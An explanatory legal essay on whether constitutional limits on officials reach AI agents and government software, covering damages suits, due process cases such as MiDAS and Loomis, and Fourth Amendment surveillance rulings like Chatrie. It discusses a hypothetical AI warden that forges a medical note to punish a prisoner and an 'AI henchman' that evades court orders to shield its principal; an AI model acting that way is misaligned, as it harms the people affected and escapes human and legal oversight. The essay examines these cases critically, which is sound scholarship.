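# Should AI agents acting for governments face the same constitutional limits as human officials?

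## How the Constitution binds officials, and where software differs

The United States Constitution limits what government may do to people. Police officers usually need a warrant to search a home, and a state agency cannot take someone's wages without giving them a chance to object. For most of American history, human officials did all the work that these limits govern, but software now does some of it. *AI Systems as State Actors* (Crawford and Schultz, 2019) describes governments using AI systems to help decide whom to release on bail and how many hours of care a disabled person receives.

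An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions on a computer towards a goal, with little human direction. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses a more demanding definition, under which the system can do anything a person can do in front of a computer, as well as a human expert would. It says that such a system, working for a government, might start legal proceedings, read tax records, decide who qualifies for benefits, fly military drones or give orders to soldiers. The definition was meant as an illustration, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues expect, in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), that legislation would need a broader one.

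Constitutional rights nearly always still apply when software carries out a government act, but the means of enforcing them are less reliable. Much of that enforcement depends on individual people. They can refuse an order, and if they carry it out, victims can sue them and prosecutors can charge them.

Three limits matter most here. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches and seizures. A search is a government intrusion on property or on a reasonable expectation of privacy. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments guarantee due process, which is fair procedure before government takes someone's life, liberty or property. It usually means notice and some kind of hearing. Separation of powers divides authority among Congress, the president and the courts so that each can check the others. It protects ordinary people as well as institutions, because a government that needs several independent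 bodies to agree has a hard time locking someone up unlawfully.

### When software does the government's act

Most constitutional rights restrict only state action, meaning conduct attributable to government. A private citizen who opens a neighbour's letters may commit a crime but does not violate the Fourth Amendment. State action is rarely in doubt when an agency runs its own software, because stopping someone's payments through a computer program is still the state's conduct.

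Courts have had little trouble applying the same due process analysis to decisions made by software as to those made by people. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a program called MiDAS in 2013 to find fraud among people who had claimed benefits. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, held that a sudden loss of benefits raised the same due process question whether a computer or a person caused it. In the same court's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the majority wrote that it would have handled the case the same way if agency staff had run the whole process.

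Governments buy much of this software from contractors. Crawford and Schultz sum up the position of many states, when challenged, as "we cannot be responsible for something we don't understand." That is a poor answer to a constitutional claim, because the agency still made the decision its own. The Constitution can also bind a private vendor as a state actor if it performs a function that traditionally and exclusively belongs to the state, if the state directs or compels its conduct, or if it acts jointly with the state. Crawford and Schultz argue that AI vendors should qualify because, unlike the maker of a word processor, they may supply the core logic of the decision that did the harm.

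Rights that depend on an official's state of mind are harder to apply to AI agents. The Eighth Amendment, which bars cruel and unusual punishments, forbids prison officials from being deliberately indifferent to a prisoner's serious medical needs. An accidental failure to provide treatment does not ordinarily support a claim. It is unclear whether an AI agent can be deliberately indifferent, and if a court decided that it cannot, the court might find that nobody had violated the right.

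*Constitutional Private Law* (2025) separates duties that officials owe to particular people, such as the duty to use only reasonable force, from rules about when a government act is valid. The duties resemble those in tort law. When Congress breaks a validity rule by exceeding its powers, its statute fails to change the law, but Congress has not breached a duty to anyone. The distinction applies quite well to software. A court can treat an AI agent's order as void without finding anyone at fault. Damages for a breach of duty are harder, because somebody must have owed the duty and broken it.

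### What restrains a human official

Governments act through people, so American law puts duties on them. Some restraints apply before any misconduct in office. Federal officials swear an oath to discharge their duties faithfully. Convicted felons generally cannot join the FBI or the armed forces and usually cannot get a security clearance, although no blanket rule keeps people with criminal records out of federal jobs. If an officer commits "high Crimes and Misdemeanors," Congress can impeach them, remove them and bar them from future office.

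Officials can also refuse orders. The law requires soldiers to disobey certain unlawful orders, including orders from the president. Civil servants also have a right to refuse unlawful orders, but O'Keefe and colleagues call its exact nature and extent unclear, so an employee who refuses can't be sure of keeping the job. Refusal also matters politically, because a leader who wants to seize power illegally needs many people to cooperate.

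Other restraints apply after officials abuse their power, including two federal criminal statutes. Section 241 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to conspire to injure, threaten or intimidate someone exercising a federal right, and Section 242 makes it a crime for an official to willfully deprive a person of such a right. Both carry the death penalty in the gravest cases. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, whom O'Keefe and colleagues quote, calls the threat of prosecuting subordinates "a very powerful check" on the executive branch.

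People can also sue officials for damages. According to EFF, a digital-rights group, Congress passed the statute known as Section 1983 in 1871, in response to state-sanctioned violence against Black people after the Civil War. It lets a person sue state and local officials for violating constitutional rights. Congress never passed an equivalent for federal officials. In 1971, the Supreme Court partly filled that gap in *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* by allowing a damages suit against federal agents over an alleged Fourth Amendment violation.

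### How far the damages suits reach

Bivens suits have nearly disappeared. The Supreme Court allowed them in two further settings, the second in 1980, and has since refused more than ten times to extend them. In *Goldey v. Fields* (2025), a federal prisoner alleged that officials had physically abused him in solitary confinement. The Court ruled that he could not seek damages under Bivens because Congress had legislated on prisoners' lawsuits without authorizing this kind, and because federal prisoners had other ways to complain, even if those might work less well than a damages suit.

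David Schultz (2026), in *When Washington Won't Answer*, describes the 1971 Bivens ruling as narrowed "to near irrelevance" and urges states to pass their own statutes. Illinois has passed one for suits against federal immigration agents. In August 2026, a federal judge allowed the Justice Department's challenge to that law to proceed, Just Security reported. The Supreme Court was meanwhile revisiting Bivens, according to Police1's *Supreme Court weighs limits on lawsuits against federal law enforcement officers* (2026).

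Section 1983 remains more viable, but qualified immunity limits it. An official owes damages only for violating a "clearly established" right, one that a reasonable official would have known about. The Supreme Court applies this test strictly. Howe's *Court reverses ruling on qualified immunity, denies review of death-row case* reports that in March 2026 the Court granted immunity to a Vermont detective whom a nonviolent protester had sued over an injury during a sit-in. The appeals court had relied on an earlier case about similar police tactics. The majority said that case did not clearly establish the right, because the earlier court had sent the claims to a jury without holding that the tactics were unconstitutional. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor accused the Court of turning the doctrine into "an absolute shield."

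Officials who lose lawsuits seldom pay the damages themselves. Their employer usually pays, a practice known as indemnification, and research that O'Keefe and colleagues cite found it to be nearly universal for police officers. This weakens the deterrent but helps victims, because a state can pay far more than a prison guard can.

Suing the official also gets the victim around sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a government for damages without its consent. Section 1983 does not override that rule for states, so that suit is often the victim's only way to get money from the state, and it is possible only if there is an official to sue.

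### The AI warden

O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate this point with a hypothetical. A prisoner in a state prison needs daily medicine for a month to avoid permanent damage to their eyesight. After the prisoner says something disrespectful to a guard, the warden decides to make an example of them and forges a note from the prison doctor telling the pharmacist to withhold the medicine. The prisoner tries to reach a lawyer to get an emergency court order, but the lawyer cannot call back until the next day, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged.

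Even if the state has very strong sovereign immunity, like Alabama, whose courts have called theirs "almost invincible," the prisoner can still sue the warden under Section 1983. The warden's qualified immunity defense would probably fail, because the Supreme Court said in 1976 that intentionally interfering with prescribed treatment violates the Eighth Amendment. The state would then probably indemnify the warden, and the prisoner would get paid.

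Now suppose the facts are the same except that the warden is an AI agent, which sends orders to the staff through a digital interface. Section 1983 creates liability only for a "person," and the AI agent is not one. Without a liable warden, the state has nothing to indemnify. The pharmacist acted on a forged note, and an innocent mistake does not ordinarily support a claim. The state itself is immune, so on these assumptions the prisoner has nobody to sue.

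One objection to the example is that the prisoner could sue the people who chose, configured and supervised the AI warden. If one of them told it to punish rude prisoners by any means available, that person would clearly be a suitable defendant. The case is harder if nobody gave such an instruction.

The Michigan litigation is the closest real test, and it is discouraging. The Sixth Circuit let a claim against agency officials go forward in 2019. By 2023 only two officials remained in the case, including a former director of the agency, and the court granted both qualified immunity. The case then concerned only four people's claims about questionnaires and notices, and no earlier decision had clearly held these unlawful in their circumstances. The court also declined to hold the two supervisors responsible for the program's other faults, because Section 1983 makes officials liable only for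 their own acts, not those of their subordinates. Judge Batchelder, dissenting, called the two "the masters of the entire MiDAS program" and would have sent the case to a jury.

The majority insisted that technology had "nothing to do with it," which seems right as a statement of the legal rule. But the rule against supervisory liability hurts victims more when software caused the harm. A victim can sue a subordinate who caused the harm, but if software caused it, the supervisors may be the only officials left to sue. The blinded prisoner would have to show that one of them personally knew of a serious risk and ignored it, which is hard if the AI warden had never forged a note before. A second victim, harmed after the first forgery came to light, would have a much better case against whoever left the system running.

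The example also leaves out the company that made the AI warden. If courts accepted Crawford and Schultz's argument about vendors, the prisoner could bring a constitutional claim against that company. The prisoner might also have an ordinary tort claim. In Michigan, claims against two private contractors were still pending when the supervisors won in 2023.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption of Alabama-style immunity. Other Michigan residents sued the unemployment agency itself under the state constitution. The state argued that no such remedy existed, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency* (2023), and Michigan law had long left the question unsettled. The case still ended in a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, which a court approved in January 2024, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance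 Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). That averages under $7,000 each. The result would also differ for a county jail, because cities and counties lack the states' immunity and count as "persons" under Section 1983 when their own policy or custom causes the violation.

The comparison changes again in a federal prison, because the human warden is already hard to sue. The Supreme Court has allowed Bivens claims in only a few settings, but one was medical care for a federal prisoner, so this victim might have a chance. The other route is the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the United States itself, with significant exceptions. That statute covers the wrongful acts of government employees, and an AI agent is not obviously an "employee," just as it is not obviously a "person."

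An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, avoids most of these problems. Sovereign immunity does not generally prevent a federal judge from ordering state officials to obey the Constitution from now on, and the prison system would still have humans in charge who could receive the order. In the example, the injunction fails because the lawyer calls back too late, and it would also fail with a human warden. If the eye damage had taken two weeks, a judge could have ordered the prison to restore the medicine in either case.

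O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that this would be enough for what they call an AI henchman, an agent that is loyal to its principal (the person or body it acts for) and obeys the law only when breaking it would harm the principal. Such an agent would look for ways around the order that did not expose its principal to punishment for contempt of court. They propose law-following AI, meaning agents designed to refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means. A cruder option is for a judge to order the officials to switch the system off.

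The prisoner therefore loses all redress only if the harm comes quickly and without warning, nobody can sue the state, and there is no claim against a vendor. Deterrence is a more general worry. A human warden who considers forging a medical note risks losing a career and possibly going to prison, even if the state would pay the damages, but an AI agent faces neither risk. O'Keefe and colleagues report that more than forty scholars at a workshop on law-following AI in Cambridge in August 2025 disagreed widely about how well liability would control private companies' AI agents. Few of them disputed that it would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters human officials. People who attend such a workshop are not a random sample, but it is hard to see what the opposing argument would be.

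## Due process when government software decides, 2008 to now

Damages and prosecutions come after the harm. Due process should prevent some of it, because the government has to explain itself and listen before it takes something away. How much explaining and listening a person gets depends on a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Judges weigh:

- the private interest that the government's action affects
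- the risk of a wrong result under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would probably help
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

In *Mathews*, the Court let the government stop Social Security disability payments without first holding an evidentiary hearing. It had required such a hearing before welfare payments were stopped in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), so a person about to lose benefits may or may not get a hearing beforehand.

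Suppose a state's software cuts a disabled woman's yearly home-care budget from $30,000 to $22,000. Her interest is strong because she may have to move into an institution. The state wants to save money and staff time. Most of the argument will be about how often the software gets budgets wrong and whether an appeal would catch the mistake. A judge would probably require a letter giving the reason for the cut, since it is cheap and would help her spot a wrong entry. She probably wouldn't get an expert to examine the software, because experts are expensive.

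### Citron's case for new procedures

The law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that courts using the test miscount the cost of that expert. Older procedures cost money each time they are used, and when the Supreme Court refused full hearings to temporarily suspended students in 1975, it had in mind the expense of a hearing at every future suspension. With software, the agency pays once to find and correct a fault, and every later case benefits at almost no extra cost. If an expert charges $50,000 to find a fault that wrongly costs 2,000 people $1,000 each, the fee far exceeds the $1,000 at stake in one person's hearing but is small compared with the $2 million lost across the program.

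Citron's broader complaint is that software blurs the line between individual decisions and general rules. People usually get some kind of hearing when an agency decides something about them in particular, such as whether they qualify for food stamps. Before adopting a general rule, an agency usually has to publish it and take public comments, but nobody gets an individual hearing. Programmers who turn rules into code can change them without meaning to, and the program applies the changed rule to each person. The public can't comment on a rule it doesn't know about, and a hearing is little use to someone who can't tell which rule the program applied.

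In Colorado, programmers changed more than 900 rules when they built the state's benefits system. Citron imagines a sixty-year-old woman there who loses her apartment, spends two weeks at her sister's and then lives on the streets. Federal law would treat her as homeless, which can mean more food stamps, but the system does not. A caseworker may have misunderstood the stay, or the code may wrongly exclude anyone who has stayed with relatives. The system also made caseworkers enter whether an applicant was a "beggar," a question with no basis in federal or state policy, and the answer may have counted against her. She could not find out why she was not treated as homeless, because the system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision.

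Citron argues that a coding mistake can amount to a new rule even if nobody meant to make policy, because courts look at what an agency does. The federal appeals court in Washington once found that an agency had made a new rule by following a policy statement in about 292 of 300 cases, and benefits software applies its mistakes far more consistently than that. When prison staff lost a prisoner's mail-order materials, the Supreme Court accepted that a lawsuit afterwards was enough, because no state can hold a hearing before an accident. A state could make the same argument about software errors, but the Court has limited this exception to losses that the state could not have foreseen, and software errors are foreseeable.

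Citron argues that hearings have another weakness, which is that the officers who run them tend to assume the computer is right. She would therefore rely less on individuals to expose faults and more on agencies to look for them.

In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) ask why an agency that automates should keep its powers. Congress and the courts let agencies govern largely because their staff have expertise and can adapt quickly. An agency gives up both when it hands its decisions to software its staff cannot explain. Calo and Citron would still let agencies adopt software, but only where it strengthens the case for trusting those agencies.

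In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt argue that much of the writing on automated decisions confuses legitimacy with virtues such as expertise or accuracy. They judge legitimacy instead by consent, public reason and democratic authorization. By that standard, elected representatives' approval of the software might matter more than whether anyone at the agency understood it.

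### Conditions on the software in Idaho and Wisconsin

Idaho gives developmentally disabled adults on Medicaid a yearly budget for care at home or in the community. An assessor records each person's needs, and software calculates the budget from those entries. For one plaintiff, the program started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then made further adjustments.

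In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held that Idaho's budget-setting tool violated due process because it was unreliable enough to deprive people of their property arbitrarily. The state had started with 3,512 people's records but could use only 733 of them to build the tool. Its own staff estimated that 10% to 15% of participants, or hundreds of people, might get too little. They knew the tool needed recalculating every year but had not done it. When staff still reconsidered budgets by hand, a review the state later abolished, they raised 62% of the ones they looked at. That figure probably overstates the tool's error rate, because people with adequate budgets had little reason to ask for a review.

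The appeals process could not make up for the loss. Officials could raise a budget only for the participant's "health and safety," a phrase that no regulation defined, and they gave no reasons when they refused. Participants could not use the scored assessment booklet at their hearings because its publisher held the copyright and feared losing sales. The judge applied the *Mathews* test and found that the risk of error outweighed the publisher's concern about sales, especially since a protective order could keep the booklet confidential.

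The court ordered Idaho to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers to plan improvements and regular testing. The state also had to define "health and safety," explain its refusals and find each participant a competent helper before confirming a cut. According to the ACLU of Idaho's page on *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state still has no fair replacement, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work.

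Wisconsin's judges were much less strict about COMPAS, a commercial program that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge refused probation, citing his high COMPAS scores among other reasons, and gave him six years of confinement followed by five of supervision. Loomis argued that he could not test the score's accuracy because the company kept the formula secret, and that the score described a group of similar offenders rather than him.

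In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It thought he had received due process because he could check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history and argue that the score was wrong. But the court barred judges from using a score to decide how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison, or as the deciding factor in whether a person can safely live under supervision. Reports containing scores must also warn judges that the formula is secret, that nobody has validated the program on Wisconsin's population, that it may rate too many minority offenders as high risk, and that it needs constant updating.

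It is hard to see how a judge should use these warnings, because they give reasons to doubt the score but no way to tell whether it is too high or too low for the defendant. The other limit is easy to satisfy, because a judge can nearly always point to other reasons for the sentence. The judge in this case said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

### Teacher scores and fraud accusations

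The Houston and Michigan rulings decided only whether people could go on suing. They put no conditions on the software.

Houston's school district bought scores from the company SAS and used them to identify teachers to dismiss. The scores compared the test-score growth of a teacher's students with the state average. SAS kept its code secret, and the district never audited the results. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than a teacher could and still failed to reproduce the scores. The district would not promptly correct even a known mistake, because it would have to pay to rerun the whole analysis, which might change every other teacher's score.

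In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed the teachers' claim about unfair procedure to go to trial. The judge relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have the samples retested because they no longer existed. Houston's teachers could not check their scores either. The judge rejected their other claims, including one that the scores were too flawed to be rational, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools." In response to the concern about trade secrets, the judge said that SAS could keep them and the district could stop firing people based on secret scores. The parties then settled. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement ended such dismissals in practice, because the district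 had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

Houston and Wisconsin both used secret formulas. The main difference was that Wisconsin's court forbade judges to treat the score as decisive, while Houston had made low scores an official ground for dismissing teachers. An AI agent that decides a case by itself looks more like the Houston system.

Michigan's MiDAS made a fraud finding, with no human involved, if someone earned money during a quarter but reported no income for any week of it, according to Justia's summary of *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). A person who worked in January and lost the job in February could fit that description without having lied. The program also made fraud findings against people who did not return its questionnaire. MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015, and its error rate reached 93%, according to the University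 of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

The agency had already switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, before either of the federal appeals court's rulings, so neither ruling stopped the software. The 2023 decision, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, did not decide whether the program's notices were constitutional. The remaining plaintiffs had received these notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money.

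State courts helped the victims more. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could seek damages from the agency under the state constitution. The vote was 4–3, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). Such damages are available unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. But the same court had ruled in 2019 that the class could include only people who first had money taken on or after March 9, 2015, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022). That helps explain why only about 3,000 of the 40,000 shared in the settlement.

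None of these programs was generative AI, and there does not appear to be a ruling from 2025 or 2026 that applies due process to a government's use of generative AI or AI agents. Courts could apply the same legal test fairly easily, but the evidence would be harder to get because a language model's workings are harder to read than Idaho's spreadsheet, which showed exactly which entry took $3,190.68 off a budget.

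### Coglianese's defense of existing law

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and David Lehr reviewed the main constitutional and administrative law doctrines and concluded that agencies can use machine learning under existing law. On due process, they argue that agencies can measure how often an algorithm is wrong, which is relevant because courts consider the risk of error under *Mathews*.

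Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, expects algorithms to make more accurate decisions than officials. He thinks they might also follow the legislature's wishes more faithfully, because someone has to state a goal precisely before a program can pursue it. He worries that automated decisions will lack empathy, but warns against overrating the empathy of human bureaucracies.

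Coglianese and Alicia Lai argued in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022) that government software should be compared with the people who would otherwise decide. In Loomis's case, the Wisconsin court similarly observed that criminal justice had often left important questions to a judge's intuition or an officer's habits. Officials also apply unwritten rules that the public never sees.

Coglianese is optimistic about automation that agencies implement responsibly, which neither Idaho nor Michigan did. Citron would object even to a program that made fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced if its code contained unpublished rules. A good average is also little help to a person whose own case went wrong. When Idaho argued that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, the judge answered that "averages do not negate specifics." Calo and Citron would add that an agency that cannot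 explain its software has lost part of its claim to make the decisions.

Coglianese seems right that software's decisions should be compared with human ones, but the agency has to make that comparison because it holds the data. A benefits recipient can't work out the error rate from one letter. Idaho had never checked how many people its tool left with too little money. Citron's demand that agencies test their own systems is therefore compatible with most of what Coglianese says, and his argument has little support without such testing.

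### Rules written in advance

In March 2024, the Biden administration's memo M-24-10 required federal agencies to assess the impact of AI that affects people's rights or safety, test it in realistic conditions and monitor it. If the AI affected rights, agencies also generally had to notify people when it contributed to a decision against them and offer human review.

The Trump administration replaced that memo in April 2025 with M-25-21. The new memo applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It kept the requirements for testing, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and appeals, and gave agencies a year to comply. It dropped the separate duty to notify people of adverse decisions. That weakens due process, because people who don't know that software was involved are unlikely to question it.

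Under both memos, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Both memos exclude AI in national security systems, and neither gives an injured person a right to sue. They apply only to federal agencies, so they would not have covered Idaho's budgets, Houston's teacher evaluations, Wisconsin's sentences or Michigan's fraud findings.

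The European Union's AI Act binds public bodies at every level. Since February 2, 2025 it has banned certain uses, including some forms of social scoring and predicting, solely from profiling, that a person will commit a crime. It classes many other government uses as high-risk, including decisions about public benefits and many uses by police, border agencies and courts, and these will require risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Public bodies will generally have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system, and people will be able to ask for an explanation of many decisions that significantly affect them. The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits.

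The EU AI Act might not have covered Michigan's MiDAS system. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and MiDAS used logic trees that the agency had programmed. American due process applies to government decisions made with either kind of software. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and it lets each member state decide to what extent its regulators can fine public bodies.

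## AI surveillance and the Fourth Amendment, 2018 to now

People notice when an agency cuts their benefits, but they may never find out that the government has read their records. If an AI agent does the reading, perhaps no official will know what the records contained. The Fourth Amendment restricts only searches and seizures, so whether it limits this kind of surveillance depends largely on whether a machine's reading counts as a search.

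### When only the software reads

Some scholars think nobody's privacy suffers until a human learns something. Boyden (2012), in *Can a Computer Intercept Your Email?*, argued that automated processing may cause harm, but not a privacy harm. Judge Richard Posner has argued that filtering software even protects privacy, because it keeps people from looking at the wrong messages. Bankston and Stepanovich, in *When Robot Eyes Are Watching You*, reject Posner's view and think a robot reading someone's email is as bad as a person reading it. It may be worse, they think, since robots work faster, on a larger scale and with perfect memories.

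The view that only humans can invade privacy sometimes favors the government, but *Automation and the Fourth Amendment*, by Matthew Tokson, uses it to defend internet users. Courts have often held that people lose their privacy rights in what they show to a company. Tokson answers that internet users have mostly shown their data to machines, and so have lost no privacy. But if a company's machines cannot invade anyone's privacy, it is hard to explain why the government's machines could.

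The Supreme Court's closest precedent is *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which federal agents pointed a thermal imager at a house to measure the heat coming from it. The Court held that this was a search even though the device collected only crude information and revealed no intimate details. The case doesn't settle whether a machine can search by itself, because the agents looked at the results. If they had left the imager recording and nobody had watched, the view that only humans can search would mean there was no search until somebody played the recording. That fits badly with the Court's old rule that a search "is good or bad when it starts."

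Two appeals courts have focused on when a person looked at the material. In a Ninth Circuit case that Alexa Sullivan describes, software flagged images in a man's email as copies of known child sexual abuse material. The court held that the government expanded the search when it opened the images. The Cato Institute's *Understanding U.S. v. Ackerman* describes a Tenth Circuit ruling that similarly distinguished matching two files' digital fingerprints from reading the email. But private companies ran the matching software in both cases, so neither court had to decide whether the government's own software can conduct a search.

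An AI agent that acts on what it reads without telling anyone is a harder case for the Fourth Amendment. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which mostly works in secret, has considered a similar case. The court supervises surveillance under Section 702, a law that lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. Americans who write to those foreigners also lose some privacy, so the law limits how analysts may query the collected messages.

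In 2023, the court approved National Security Agency rules that exempt automated "processing," such as labeling and sorting, from the limits on queries. According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a student note in the Texas Law Review, the exemption ends when software shows information to a person or makes "affirmative use" of it with no human involved. The court's example of affirmative use was an algorithm that adds an American to a no-fly list.

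The note tries to save the human-only view by asking whether information becomes observable outside the machine. A no-fly listing does, so it deserves scrutiny. That result seems right, though a simpler reason is that the government has used the information against someone. The passenger is harmed just as much if nobody at the agency knows why they cannot board.

According to the note, these rulings require a human analyst to start every query. The analyst must give a fact-based reason before looking at the data, which current AI would probably struggle to do. This requirement limits AI agents, but it comes from Section 702's procedures, not directly from the Constitution.

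How the Fourth Amendment applies to an agent that reads a million people's messages and acts on none of them is unresolved. The surveillance court considered automated processing less intrusive than human review. That is plausible for software that sorts messages and keeps nothing else, but less so for an agent that retains what it read, because an official could ask it for a summary the next day.

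### From bank records to phone locations

Most of the information an AI agent would look for about a person is in companies' files. In the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that people had no reasonable expectation of privacy in checks they gave to a bank or phone numbers they dialed, because they had voluntarily handed this information over. This rule, known as the third-party doctrine, lets the government get such records without a warrant.

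In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine, under which the Fourth Amendment generally does not protect information people share with a business, to records of which cell towers a phone had used. Police investigating a string of robberies had ordered a phone company to hand over seven days of a suspect's records without a warrant. The Court said such records are far more revealing than bank checks, and that people do not really "share" them, because it is hard to live without a phone. It did not decide whether obtaining less than seven days of records counts as a search.

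The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* on June 29, 2026. The case began in May 2019, when a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Security footage appeared to show him talking on a phone, but the police had no suspect. They got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were near a crime scene. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about twenty meters.

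The warrant worked in three steps:

1. Google gave the police anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union during a one-hour period.
2. The police picked nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including movements outside the circle.
3. The police picked three of the nine, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie.

The Court held 6–3 that the police had conducted a search. Justice Kagan wrote for five justices that the short period did not matter, since police could choose any two hours from a complete record. It also did not matter that Chatrie had turned the service on, because Google repeatedly prompted people to do so and nearly everything on a smartphone requires some kind of opt-in.

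Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but thought the data was Chatrie's property. He also said the government conducted a search when it compelled Google to "rummage through" the data at the first step, before any officer had examined it. His view comes close to holding that a machine's reading is enough to count as a search, but no other justice joined him. The majority described the search as happening when the police acquired the data.

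Justice Alito, joined in part by Justices Thomas and Barrett, argued in dissent that Chatrie had volunteered his data and that two hours of movements around a public place revealed little. He also asked why location data should be protected when bank records, Google searches and Venmo payments are not. The majority had no clear answer. Courts will have to face that question soon, because an AI agent could infer as much about someone's health or religion from a year of purchases as from a year of locations.

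Alito also complained that the ruling would not help Chatrie, because courts usually admit evidence that police obtained by relying on a warrant in good faith. That may well be true, but the Court left the good-faith question to the Fourth Circuit, along with whether the warrant was valid at each step.

Justice Jackson would have held at least the second and third steps invalid, because the warrant did not say how officers should choose which users to look at more closely. The officers first asked for further data on all 19 users and shortened the list only because Google insisted. The same objection would apply if police let an AI agent choose, unless a judge had approved its criteria.

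### Measuring a scan

*Chatrie* did not decide how big the search was. This matters because a limitless search is unconstitutional even with a warrant. In *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), Stanford law professor Orin Kerr asks whether courts should measure a search by the size of the database, the filter setting or the number of hits. The first step of the *Chatrie* warrant is a much larger search under some of these measures than others.

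| Measure | The first step in *Chatrie* | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Size of database | 592 million accounts | No warrant could authorize it |
| Filter setting | Phones within 150 meters during one hour | A narrow enough warrant could authorize it |
| Number of hits | 19 users | The search looks small, but nobody knows its size beforehand |

Kerr argues that the filter setting should matter most, because it determines what people can learn from the results. Almost all of the 592 million users were nowhere near Midlothian, and police learn nothing interesting from finding out that a phone was somewhere else on the planet. In his *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026), Kerr compares this to a police dog that sniffs a suitcase and does not alert. Counting only hits, however, could understate what police learn. If they ask whether one man's phone was at a psychiatric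 clinic last Tuesday, they learn something even when the answer is no.

The Fifth Circuit had taken the opposite view in 2024, ruling that geofence warrants "are general warrants categorically prohibited by the Fourth Amendment," as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. General warrants let the king's officers search wherever they liked, and the Fourth Amendment was written to ban them. The court objected that Google had to search its whole database and that police could not name any particular user. Kerr replies that the size of a database depends on how a company designs its network, and that police have long been able to search for evidence of a crime without a suspect.

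Kerr's argument seems stronger for geofences. If a warrant's validity depended on database size, Google could make a warrant valid by splitting its records into smaller files. *Chatrie* does give the other side some support. Kagan described the danger as the government's power to look up anyone's movements, which she called "a virtual panopticon," and said that choosing a few hours did not make the invasion smaller. But she was explaining why this counted as a search, and the Court left the argument about general warrants to the Fourth Circuit.

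Language models raise a different problem. Kerr's brief calls a digital filter "dumb" because it only checks for a match, like a key in a lock. If police told an AI agent in one sentence to read everyone's messages and list people who might become violent, the agent would have to judge every person in the database. Kerr's article covers AI queries, and his test, which asks what the output reveals about the data, could treat this one as very broad. But a judge who can see how big a 150-meter circle is cannot tell from a prompt what the model will treat as a sign of violence.

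*Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) argues that scans can avoid many problems of mass surveillance if they report details only when confidence is high and withhold whatever is irrelevant to the crime. This works only if that confidence is justified. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a Michigan Law Review essay on Kerr's recent book, begins with Randal Reid, whom police arrested in Georgia for stealing purses in Louisiana. Facial recognition software had misidentified him, and he had never been to Louisiana.

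### Data the government buys or already holds

In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, police compelled companies to hand over location records. Agencies can also buy location data from brokers, who often get it from phone apps. Under *Chatrie*, police intrude on people's privacy when they "demand the information," and a purchase is not a demand. Kerr would leave purchased data outside the Fourth Amendment. The usual argument is that a company may choose to hand over its own records, just as a witness may choose to talk to the police. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory* counters that agencies hide these purchases, which makes it hard for voters or legislators to object.

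A lawyer challenging a government purchase of data could quote another passage of *Chatrie*, in which the Court denied that people who use their phones in ordinary ways have shared information that can then be "freely passed on to the government." It would be odd if a company could sell the government data that it can't freely give away. But the Court was discussing a warrant, so the passage doesn't settle whether the government can buy the data.

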